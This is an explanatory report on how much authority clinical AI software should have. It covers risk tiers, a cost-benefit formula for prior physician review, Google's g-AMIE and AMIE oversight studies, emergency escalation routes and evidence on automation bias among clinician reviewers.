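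1. Divide the workflow into separate tasks, such as summarising a history or reviewing medication.
2. Give each task a tier according to its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can check the output and how much it depends on a physician's judgement.
3. Check for reasons to review it more closely, such as irreversible consequences or a conflict between the software and the clinician.
4. Specify who may act on the output, who must approve it and when to get a second opinion.

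The last column of this table is an approximate comparison with Liu and Liu's scale.

| Tier | Role of the software | Examples | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, nondelegable | Provides information or options only | Final diagnosis, choice of treatment, chemotherapy dosing, withholding urgent care | A0 or A1 |
| 1, assistive | Drafts or summarises for a clinician to check | Clinical notes, medication histories | A0 or A1 |
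| 2, supervised analytic | Makes suggestions that a clinician must accept, change or reject | Possible diagnoses, warnings about drug interactions | A1 or A2 |
| 3, conditionally delegated | Acts within predefined rules, with later monitoring | Follow-up scheduling, low-risk triage of stable referrals | A3 |

No tier permits the adaptive management of A4. A task can also move to a more restrictive tier when the patient is unstable, data are missing, the software is operating outside its validated conditions, or an error would be hard to reverse. The man's request might start as routine scheduling in tier 3, but the jaw ache should move it out of that tier.

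*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting software act alone for some patients and support a clinician with the others. This could suit prescription renewals, since many are for patients whose treatment and symptoms haven't changed. The difficulty is deciding which cases the software should handle alone. The test of psychiatric chatbots showed that a model's own confidence is a poor guide, but missing or unclear answers in a four-value record would be a simple reason to send a case to a clinician.

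These frameworks are still proposals. Pan and colleagues have no prospective evidence that theirs improves care, and Liu and Liu want independent researchers to test whether different people would assign the same action to the same level.

### Hard cases for the criteria

Most proposals rely on some combination of severity, reversibility, urgency and ease of checking. These criteria are sensible, but a service that applies them mechanically will misclassify some actions.

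**Severity** depends on which mistake the service considers, so the assessment has to include whatever the action prevents from happening. Sending an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it usually does that person little harm, while failing to send one can be fatal. For the man with the jaw ache, the main danger of renewing a familiar blood-pressure tablet is that the renewal ends his contact with the practice, even though it seems a minor action.

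**Reversibility** can be misleading when it refers only to the computer record. Staff can move an appointment with a click, but they can't undo the three weeks a patient has already waited. They can reopen a closed request only if they know there is a reason to. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, offer a more useful version of this criterion for machines that act physically on patients, such as devices that reposition them. They ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and whether the possible consequences are limited. A request closed in error is easy to reopen, but it fails the detection condition because staff may not notice the error.

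The time available to correct an error also differs between patients. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes reducing the software's authority as the chance of correcting an error in a particular patient declines. The proposal also considers whether staff could actually take over.

**Urgency** can be a reason for or against review. Pan and colleagues include time-critical consequences among the grounds for keeping a task with a physician, but a patient with a suspected heart attack can be harmed by waiting for that physician. When care can't wait, they have staff act immediately and document a review afterwards. It helps to ask what happens to the patient while approval is pending. A patient who stays on an effective drug while a doctor considers a change may lose very little, but a patient who waits without an ambulance can be harmed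 by the delay.

**Ease of checking** can depend on what is on the screen. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a renewal matches the last prescription, but can't tell from the summary that it has left out a jaw ache. Adding an approval button does little good when the important part of a decision is hard to check. For such tasks, Pan and colleagues propose that the physician make the judgement and the software supply only information or options. For the man, this would probably mean a doctor talking to him.

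Pan and colleagues also consider whether bias in the software could distort a recommendation. One doctor can rarely detect this from a single case. They therefore want hospitals to identify in advance the decisions and patient groups for which the software performed worse in local tests, and to require closer review in those cases.

### Machines that already act alone

Severe and irreversible actions do not always need prior approval. Implantable defibrillators, in use since 1980, monitor the heart and deliver an electric shock when they detect a rhythm that could kill the patient. Nobody approves each shock, because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds and die within minutes. An unnecessary shock is painful, frightening and occasionally dangerous, but failing to deliver a needed one is usually much worse.

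Many public defibrillators wait for a bystander to press a button before delivering a shock. The machine analyses the heart rhythm and permits a shock only if it finds a rhythm that a shock can treat. The bystander checks that nobody is touching the patient, which is important but does not authorise the treatment. Most bystanders could not tell whether the machine had interpreted the rhythm correctly.

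Automated insulin pumps change the dose too often for a clinician to approve each change. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and software adjusts the insulin in response. Many systems do this every five minutes, or 288 times a day for each patient. A clinician and the patient set the pump up together, and with most systems the patient still enters meals. Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so safety depends on small doses, upper limits, repeated measurements and the patient's ability to stop the pump or eat sugar.

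The blood thinner warfarin also needs repeated dose changes, but these are usually days or weeks apart. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes an illustrative scenario in which software tracks the patient's blood tests, alerts staff immediately to critical values and schedules a review of borderline ones. A human must approve any change of dose. A wrong dose of either drug can kill, so severity alone doesn't explain why only the warfarin changes need approval. A change of warfarin dose can usually wait for a clinician, but an insulin pump would be useless if someone had to approve each adjustment.

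These devices are a good argument for delegating narrow actions with quick feedback, but a weak one for delegating triage. They treat patients whom a doctor has already assessed or, with public defibrillators, people who have collapsed. They also measure the relevant quantity directly, whereas a triage app often has to rely on what the patient chooses to mention. If a pump gives too much insulin, the sensor should soon show falling glucose, but an app that wrongly closes the man's request may receive no further information about him.

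### When prior review does more good than harm

The criteria can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose the software proposes an action, and a reviewer sees it before it takes effect:

- *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong proposal.
- *H* is the harm that the correction avoids.
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer spoils a right proposal, for instance by cancelling it.
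- *W* is the harm from spoiling it.
- *D* is the average cost of delay per case.

Without review, the expected harm from wrong proposals is *p·H*. With review, only the wrong proposals that the reviewer fails to correct still cause this harm, which leaves *p*·(1 − *c*)·*H*. The reduction is *p·c·H*. But the reviewer also spoils some right proposals, which adds (1 − *p*)·*f·W*, and every case waits, which adds *D*. Prior review therefore reduces the total expected harm if:

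*p·c·H* > (1 − *p*)·*f·W* + *D*

Here are two cases with invented numbers. Harm is in arbitrary units, but the scale is the same throughout.

| | New prescription | Ambulance call |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the proposal is wrong (*p*) | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects it (*c*) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of spoiling a right proposal (*f*) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
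| Harm from spoiling it (*W*) | 5 | 200 |
| Cost of delay (*D*) | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Benefit of review** | **1.8** | **0.36** |
| **Cost of review** | **0.6** | **2.8** |

In the example, human review helps with the prescription but does harm with the ambulance, even though the software is wrong ten times as often about ambulances. Most of those errors send an ambulance to someone who doesn't need one, whereas the reviewer occasionally cancels an ambulance for someone who does. The example also assumes that review causes no delay, and any delay would make the result worse.

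With the other figures in the calculation unchanged, reviewing the prescription is worthwhile only if the reviewer corrects more than about 20% of wrong proposals, and reviewing the ambulance call only if the reviewer cancels fewer than about 1 in 390 justified calls. If the software improved so that fewer than about 1% of its proposed prescriptions were wrong, the same review of prescriptions would no longer be worthwhile.

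A case that fails this test may still be worth reviewing later. Suppose a pharmacist reviews each new prescription the next day, with the same values of *c* and *f* but no delay for the patient. This does better than prior review if the pharmacist can still prevent more than about 72% of the harm that a correction beforehand would have avoided. That might be realistic for a drug that causes harm only after weeks, but not for one that could cause a severe allergic reaction with the first tablet.

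In practice, *c* is unlikely to stay constant as the number of approvals grows. If tired reviewers corrected only 15% of wrong prescriptions, the benefit in the example would fall to 0.45, less than the cost. Pan and colleagues warn that checks applied too broadly can cause delays and alert fatigue, where staff stop paying attention to warnings. They would reserve mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions. In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai (2026) similarly wants software to prepare low-risk work for review and deliberately slow clinicians down at high-risk steps. In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) add that tools can increase clinicians' workload if they leave clinicians to interpret every output and carry out every step.

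The formula leaves out some reasons to want a human decision. A patient may want someone to explain the decision and answer for it, and the law may require a clinician's approval whatever the calculation shows. The numbers are also hard to obtain, especially *f*, because a study that counts only the software's errors will not show how many correct proposals the reviewers wrongly overrode.

### Raising and lowering urgency

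The ambulance result depends mainly on how much more harm a missing ambulance does than an unnecessary journey. If the software instead proposes to cancel an ambulance, a wrong proposal could do 200 units of harm, while a reviewer who wrongly keeps the ambulance does only 2. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, *c* and *f* are as before and delay does 0.5 units of harm, the benefit of review is 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6, and the harm is about 0.54. Even a reviewer who wrongly kept half of the unnecessary ambulances would do more good than harm.

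There is a case for letting software raise a patient's urgency by itself but requiring a qualified person to authorise any reduction. The patient should keep the higher urgency until that person has decided. Pan and colleagues' examples support this approach, because withholding urgent care is among the tasks they would not delegate, and they list no similar ban on bringing care forward.

A service has to define what counts as lowering a patient's urgency. Changing a nurse's rating from "urgent" to "routine" clearly does. The man with the jaw ache has no earlier rating, but he has asked his practice for help and would normally expect someone to deal with the request. Self-care advice gives him less than that, and closing the request gives him nothing further, so both should count as lowering the urgency even though no rating has changed.

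The asymmetry has a limit, because false alarms use time that other patients need. In the earlier example with 1,000 calls, the protocol engine flagged 18 of the 20 emergencies and 196 other calls. Acting on whichever answer was more urgent, the engine's or the language model's, caught 19.7 emergencies on average but raised false alarms to about 314.

Suppose these calls arrive in one day, and nurses have 40 hours in total and spend ten minutes on each flagged call. They can handle 240 calls, which is enough for all 214 that the engine alone flags. The combined system flags about 333, so about 93 patients get no call from a nurse that day. If the nurses can't tell which flagged calls are most urgent, those 93 will include between five and six emergencies on average, over three times the 1.7 additional emergencies that the combined system found.

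Overload also makes unnecessary ambulance journeys more harmful. Such a journey may do little harm when crews are free, but when all of them are busy, it delays an ambulance for someone else. If the other figures in the example stayed the same, reviewing calls before dispatch would start to help once the harm from an unnecessary journey rose from 2 to about 16. A service can often avoid choosing between review and immediate dispatch by sending the ambulance at once and having a clinician phone the patient while it is on the way. The clinician can then redirect the crew if the call was clearly a false alarm.

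Services that let software raise urgency therefore need to monitor false alarms and waiting times. They can revise the rules that produce many alarms and few emergencies, or give nurses a way to sort flagged calls quickly. Letting the software lower urgency whenever the queue gets long would be more dangerous, because that is when staff would be least able to notice its mistakes.

### Nine actions and the authorisation they need

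This table applies the criteria and the calculation to common actions. It is a starting point for a service without strong local evidence. "Source" means a published proposal directly supports the requirement, and "reasoning" means the requirement follows from the arguments above.

| Action | Authorisation | Why | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an ambulance | None beforehand, later review of every case | Delay or a wrong cancellation can be fatal | Reasoning |
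| Raising urgency | None beforehand, sampled review of false alarms | A missed emergency usually costs more than an extra check | Reasoning |
| Lowering urgency | Prior review by a clinician | A wrong reduction can delay urgent care, and the patient can keep the higher urgency meanwhile | Source for withholding urgent care (Pan and colleagues), reasoning for smaller reductions |
| Advising self-care | Prior review, unless a tested protocol has ruled out every relevant red flag | The patient may have no further contact with anyone | Reasoning |
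| Ordering a test | Delegated for low-risk tests under a protocol, otherwise prior review | The test may be harmless, but someone must act on the result | Reasoning |
| Renewing a drug | Prior review, unless the service has evidence for delegating a narrow group of renewals | The drug may be familiar while the patient's condition has changed | Reasoning |
| Starting a drug | Prior review by a prescriber, who makes the choice of treatment | A new drug can cause serious harm and depends on the whole history | Source (Pan and colleagues) |
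| Changing a dose | Prior review, except in devices approved for automatic dosing | A wrong dose can do serious harm, and most changes can wait | Source for warfarin and chemotherapy (Dinc and Ardic, Pan and colleagues), reasoning for other drugs |
| Closing a request | Prior review if it mentions any symptom that nobody has dealt with | Nobody may look at the request again | Reasoning |

Prescription renewals are probably the most disputed action in the table. Patients can be harmed if they run out of tablets while waiting for a signature, and many renewals are uneventful. But the man's case shows that a patient can change while the drug and dose stay the same. Utah is testing in stages whether software can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

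Tests can also be riskier than they look. A blood test does little direct harm, but an abnormal result that nobody reads may be worse than no test, because the patient will assume someone has checked it. A normal result can also mislead, as when a heart tracing taken at rest looks normal in a person with angina. If the app ordered a tracing for the man and closed his request when the result was normal, it would have used a delegated test to lower his urgency without a clinician's approval.

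In the man's case, the actions need to be separate. The app could raise the urgency of his request at once because of the jaw ache, draft the renewal for a prescriber to approve, and leave the request open until a clinician has spoken to him. Some products may renew a prescription and close the request in a single step. That step needs prior review even if the service has good evidence for delegating the renewal, because closing the request removes the last chance for someone to ask him about his jaw.

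## Physician review before advice reaches the patient

If a doctor has to approve every piece of advice, patients can get advice only when a doctor is free. Software can ease this by taking the history at any hour and withholding its conclusions until a doctor has read the case. In 2025, Google tested this arrangement with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a restricted version of its medical chatbot AMIE, and reported the results in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases accepted nearly all of its messages, but their edits seldom improved its diagnoses and more often made them worse.

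### A history without advice

g-AMIE has three parts, or agents, all based on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The **dialogue agent** interviews the patient. It starts with a general history, then draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. At the end it summarises what the patient said, asks for corrections, invites questions and explains that a doctor will review the case.

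The **guardrail agent** checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, making up to three attempts. Advice means a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle, tailored to the patient. g-AMIE could ask the man with the jaw ache whether the pain eases when he stops climbing, but it couldn't tell him that he might have angina or needs a heart tracing.

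It isn't always clear what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, with 80% agreement. The model behind the guardrail agent matched labels based on the two most consistent students about 96% of the time.

When the conversation ends, the **note agent** writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four sections: Subjective (the patient's account), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (possible diagnoses) and Plan (next steps). The agent writes the first two sections from the transcript, then writes the assessment and plan from those sections and the transcript. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient. Because the agent goes back to the transcript each time, a detail missing from the first section can still influence the diagnosis.

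Sending that message is an A2 action on Liu and Liu's scale because the software prepares it and a doctor releases it. But no human checks g-AMIE's replies in the conversation before the patient reads them. If a reply makes a symptom sound harmless without naming a diagnosis, only the guardrail agent could stop it, and that agent is designed to detect advice rather than false reassurance.

### The review screen

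Vedadi and colleagues designed the review screen, which they call the clinician cockpit, with the help of ten outpatient physicians. All ten wanted SOAP notes, the ability to edit them, and access to the full conversation.

The screen has the patient's main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the four sections of the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the complaint, the note and the draft message.

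The doctor can then authorise the advice by sending the message, with or without edits. If there isn't enough information, the doctor can instead send a standard message asking for a follow-up consultation. In the study, this meant another text consultation, not an in-person appointment.

These options are too limited for a real service. Physicians cannot telephone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance from the screen. Vedadi and colleagues later interviewed seven of the reviewing physicians, whose suggestions included adding all three.

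### Sixty scenarios and three kinds of interviewer

The study used a format from medical examinations, in which actors play patients with scripted illnesses. An actor played each of the 60 scenarios three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can diagnose and treat patients, often with some oversight from a physician.

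Like g-AMIE, the two clinician groups had to take a history without giving advice, then write a note and a draft message. One group was 20 primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The other was ten nurse practitioners, with a median of eight years, and ten physician assistants, with a median of six.

Another 20 physicians, all experienced in supervising colleagues, reviewed the cases on the screen. They were told to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. A further 19 physicians then rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the final decisions.

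*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that the actors, reviewers and raters did not know who had taken each history. Some may have guessed, since g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
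| Definitely gave individual advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| First diagnosis right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated poor or very poor | 20% | 25% | 35% |

g-AMIE's possible breaches of the restriction were mild. In one, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings would be helpful. By contrast, one of the physicians told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he or she would order blood tests, before any reviewer had seen the plan. A single rater judged each conversation, so the difference between 90.0% and 91.7% means very little.

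Each scenario came with a list of ten red flags to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, while the two clinician groups covered 40.0% and 51.7%. A good clinician would not normally ask about all ten, so leaving some out is not necessarily an oversight.

Software based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that g-AMIE used, scored the diagnoses against the answer key. This might have favoured g-AMIE, but the human raters also judged its diagnoses more appropriate than those of either clinician group.

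The comparison is also unfair to the clinicians in other ways. They had no training in this way of working, and few would normally take a history by typing. Doctors learn to link their questions to possible diagnoses and are used to telling patients what they think. The study therefore doesn't show that g-AMIE takes better histories than clinicians do in ordinary practice, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against that conclusion.

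Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but the consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study, not from either control group. Typing is slow, so the saving might be smaller compared with a telephone call. Within the study, g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

### What the reviewers' edits achieved

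Reviewers accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, but the raters approved of the final decision in only 30 cases. In 26 cases, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, either because it needed further changes or because it should have gone out as g-AMIE wrote it. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that the advice was right or that the review improved it.

The edits had a worse effect on the diagnoses. They improved rated diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), left it unchanged in 43 (71.7%) and reduced it in 13 (21.7%).

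In some of the 43 unchanged cases, the reviewer may have been right to change nothing. g-AMIE's full list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 91.7% of scenarios, so reviewers often had little to correct. When a reviewer leaves a good diagnosis alone, the case still counts as one that edits didn't improve.

The 13 cases in which the diagnosis got worse are harder to dismiss, though chance may explain some of them. Ratings vary, so a diagnosis that scores unusually well the first time tends to score lower the second, even if nobody has changed it. g-AMIE's diagnoses also started with high ratings, so they had more room to fall. Edits improved the diagnosis more often when the clinicians had written the notes, in 20% of the physicians' cases and 16.7% of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

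The reviewers may also have had goals that the raters did not measure. They often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by removing the reasons for its diagnoses. In the interviews, reviewers said they wrote for several readers at once, including the patient, other clinicians and whoever handled the billing, and found this mentally demanding. A shorter note may be more useful in a busy clinic, even if a rater with an answer key finds it less complete.

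The earlier calculation of when prior review does more good than harm used an invented 2% chance that a reviewer spoils a correct proposal. Here, edits lowered the rating of the diagnosis about ten times as often (21.7%). A lower rating isn't the same as a wrong diagnosis, so this figure can't simply replace the 2%. But a service that assumes its reviewers never make anything worse will probably overestimate the benefit of review.

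Reviewers saw a clinically important reason to edit about 40% of sections across all three groups, most often the plan. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to improve the follow-up advice but made the choice of tests worse. Reviewers also often added advice on when a patient needed more urgent care. g-AMIE was slightly weaker in this area than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so review may have helped most there.

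One scenario involved a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain who had twice vomited what looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of stomach bleeding. g-AMIE's draft message recommended an urgent camera examination of her stomach. The reviewer added that she should go to hospital immediately if the vomiting returned before the examination, especially with blood or severe pain. This addition could matter more to her than anything else in the message, but it would not improve the rating of the diagnosis.

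The reviewers also seem to have been good at correcting false statements in g-AMIE's notes, since they could check the notes against the transcript. Such statements can have serious consequences. In one note, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely because that pain was missing.

Even after review, raters scored the overall quality of 12 of g-AMIE's 60 cases as poor or very poor, which on the rating scale meant that a clinically significant error had gone uncorrected or the reviewer had made the wrong decision. These 12 cases are a more useful warning about safety than the 30 decisions the raters did not fully approve, because many of those may have involved less important edits. The reviewers and raters had the same median experience, 12 years, so some of the low ratings may reflect ordinary disagreement between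 doctors.

Vedadi and colleagues expect that training and familiarity with the system would improve the results. The reviewers had little preparation, could not contact the patient and did not know which tests or clinics would be available, all of which probably made their decisions worse. But the study may also have been easier than daily work. The 20 reviewers shared about 180 cases, around nine each, which is too few to show what happens when someone approves such messages all day.

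The actors could not come to harm, so the study can't show whether review prevents harm. The researchers also did not plant known errors in the notes, which would have been the simplest way to measure how many dangerous errors a reviewer catches. The study does show that experienced physicians, who had the transcript and could change anything in the note, did not reliably improve the software's diagnoses. A service shouldn't assume that adding an approval step makes its advice safer.

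### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

The later study by Brodeur and colleagues used real patients and a different kind of supervision. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston clinic completed a conversation with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. This version of AMIE could give patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor.

A physician watched every conversation live through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The supervisor stayed out of sight but had to interrupt in any of four situations:

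- There was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

Straight after the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient to answer questions and correct any errors. A different clinician saw the patient at the appointment.

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations. This is encouraging but does not rule out a fairly high rate of serious problems. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

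The supervisors did speak to three patients. In one case, the supervisor corrected a surgery date, as described earlier. In another, the supervisor asked more about the patient's symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and in the third, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. So although no conversation met the criteria for stopping, a physician thought that two of the 100 patients needed further questions or advice about an emergency.

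Before the study began, clinic staff excluded anyone who needed emergency care. The study also excluded patients with known pregnancy or mental health complaints. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether it can do so safely with real patients. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

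Independent physicians found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patients and read both their records and AMIE's transcript. AMIE's plans never reached the patients or their clinicians, so the study did not test whether acting on them would be safe. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) point out in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study also had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved on the clinic's usual way of working.

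Live supervision took extra physician time, because one physician watched the chat and another clinician later saw the patient. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen, and about 7% could not take part fully because of problems with their devices.

### Live and delayed supervision compared

Some commercial services use arrangements between these two. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, and K Health, an American online clinic. Patients choose whether to use Mo, which does not handle high-risk conversations.

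| Arrangement | When a clinician checks | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | Throughout the conversation | Stop it, and correct errors with the patient straight afterwards |
| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each reply | Edit the reply or take over, then write the patient a summary |
| K Health | After the AI interview | Speak to the patient and decide on treatment |
| g-AMIE | Later, with no set time limit | Edit and send the message, or ask for another consultation |

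Live supervision gives a clinician the best chance of noticing that a patient is in immediate danger, but it doesn't let the clinician review advice before the patient sees it. In Boston, AMIE's suggested diagnoses appeared on the patient's screen as the supervisor watched, and the supervisor could correct them only afterwards. With g-AMIE, a physician reads the diagnosis before the patient does, but nobody is watching if the patient gets worse.

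Delayed review is also much easier to provide on a large scale. Doctors can review cases when they have time, including those from patients in another time zone, and spend longer on difficult ones. Mo's 15-minute limit is a compromise, but it still requires a doctor to be available whenever patients are using the service.

In Boston, AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Like the psychiatric chatbots' confidence, it did not indicate accuracy. That makes it a poor basis for choosing which conversations to supervise, although supervising only the low-confidence ones would save money.

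Nobody has compared live and delayed supervision directly. The two Google studies used different versions of AMIE, and one involved actors while the other involved patients. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial in February with the American company Included Health, subject to ethical approval. The trial may at least show how AI consultations compare with ordinary care. Google has since used AMIE in video consultations with actors, but still describes it as a research system.

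### Why emergencies need a separate route

In the scenario about the woman with stomach pain, g-AMIE had asked many questions and was about to finish when she mentioned the coffee grounds. It replied that this could be a sign of something significant and added it to her information. The conversation ended after she asked about further tests and g-AMIE told her that a doctor would review the case and that she would receive instructions by email.

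g-AMIE was following its instructions. Under the study's definition, a recommendation tailored to the patient's needs counts as individual advice, and telling her to go to hospital would probably have been exactly that. The restriction that kept unreviewed diagnoses from her also stood in the way of urgent advice. The reviewer's warning was good, but she would have received it only when the email arrived and she read it.

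Holding advice until a doctor has reviewed it delays help in an emergency, however good the doctor is. Suppose a service handles 500 conversations a week, 1% of them are emergencies, and a doctor reads each case four hours later on average. Even if the doctor recognises every emergency, five patients a week will wait about four hours to be told to get help. Putting urgent cases at the front of the queue would shorten the wait, but only if a doctor is on duty to read them.

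A service with delayed review therefore needs a second route that works during the conversation:

- Fixed rules should check each message from the patient for red flags as it arrives, including anything the patient adds at the end.
- Clinicians should approve standard emergency instructions in advance, and the software should be free to give them despite the ban on individual advice.
- The same alert should go to a person on duty, who can telephone the patient or send an ambulance.
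- Everyone who has to wait should know what to do if they get worse and when to expect an answer.

Software can reasonably give emergency instructions without prior approval because they only raise the urgency of the patient's case. The doctor can still review the case afterwards and decide what treatment the patient needs. Allowing this does not weaken the case for authorising other advice beforehand.

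The language model shouldn't be the only thing that triggers this route. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) describes a newer Google system that can see and hear the patient. In 120 simulated video consultations, primary care physicians did better than the AI overall, particularly at identifying red flags. g-AMIE, by contrast, had the advantage on red flags. The results may differ because the physicians in the video consultations could talk to the patients and work in a more familiar way.

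For the man with the jaw ache, delayed review could work if the ache still goes away when he rests and a doctor is certain to read his case the same day. But if he writes that it has now come on while he was sitting down and isn't going away, the app should tell him to call an ambulance at once, before a doctor reads his case.

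## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A doctor's approval protects the man with the jaw ache only if the doctor notices when the software is wrong. The reviewers in the g-AMIE study worsened more diagnoses than they improved, but nobody had planted errors for them to find. Other researchers have planted errors and found that clinicians often accept the wrong advice. Some have also tested how clinicians respond to correct advice, and found that they often ignore it.

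### Accepting wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

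Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, and 18 points for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, the gap on the three flawed cases was about twice as large, roughly 28 and 37 points.

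The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without any advice.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

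| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Participants in such experiments know that they can't harm a patient, and may take less care than they would at work. But clinicians make the same mistake with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

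### Why reviewers miss errors

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The experiments above mostly tested errors of commission. A doctor who renews the man's tablets because nothing on the screen mentions his jaw makes an error of omission. That doctor has even less to react to than a radiologist who can see both a wrong suggestion and the mammogram.

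The same paper lists high workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. All of these conditions could easily apply to someone approving a long queue of AI summaries between appointments.

Good software also makes its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a pharmacist approves 200 renewals a day and one request in 1,000 hides a danger like the man's. The pharmacist will see such a case about once every five working days. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time. Almost every careful check confirms what the software proposed, so the pharmacist has little reason to keep making the effort. If nobody follows up with the patients, the pharmacist may never learn about a missed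 case.

Errors were common in the experiments. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment. People who see errors that often may well become suspicious, so these results may overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in a service where errors are rare, although the artificial setting could bias the results the other way.

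### Ignoring right advice

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen had the opposite problem. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls and estimated every second whether the patient's heart had stopped. The software predates today's chatbots, but the trial is still a good test of what happens when a human must act on a sensitive detector's alerts.

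Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. The software detected 85.0% of these arrests, and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. When the software suspected an arrest, the researchers randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or send an ambulance and a physician at once.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The alerts didn't make recognition faster either. In 22 calls, the dispatcher didn't recognise the arrest even with the alert on the screen.

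The trial could not have detected a small benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to find a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points.

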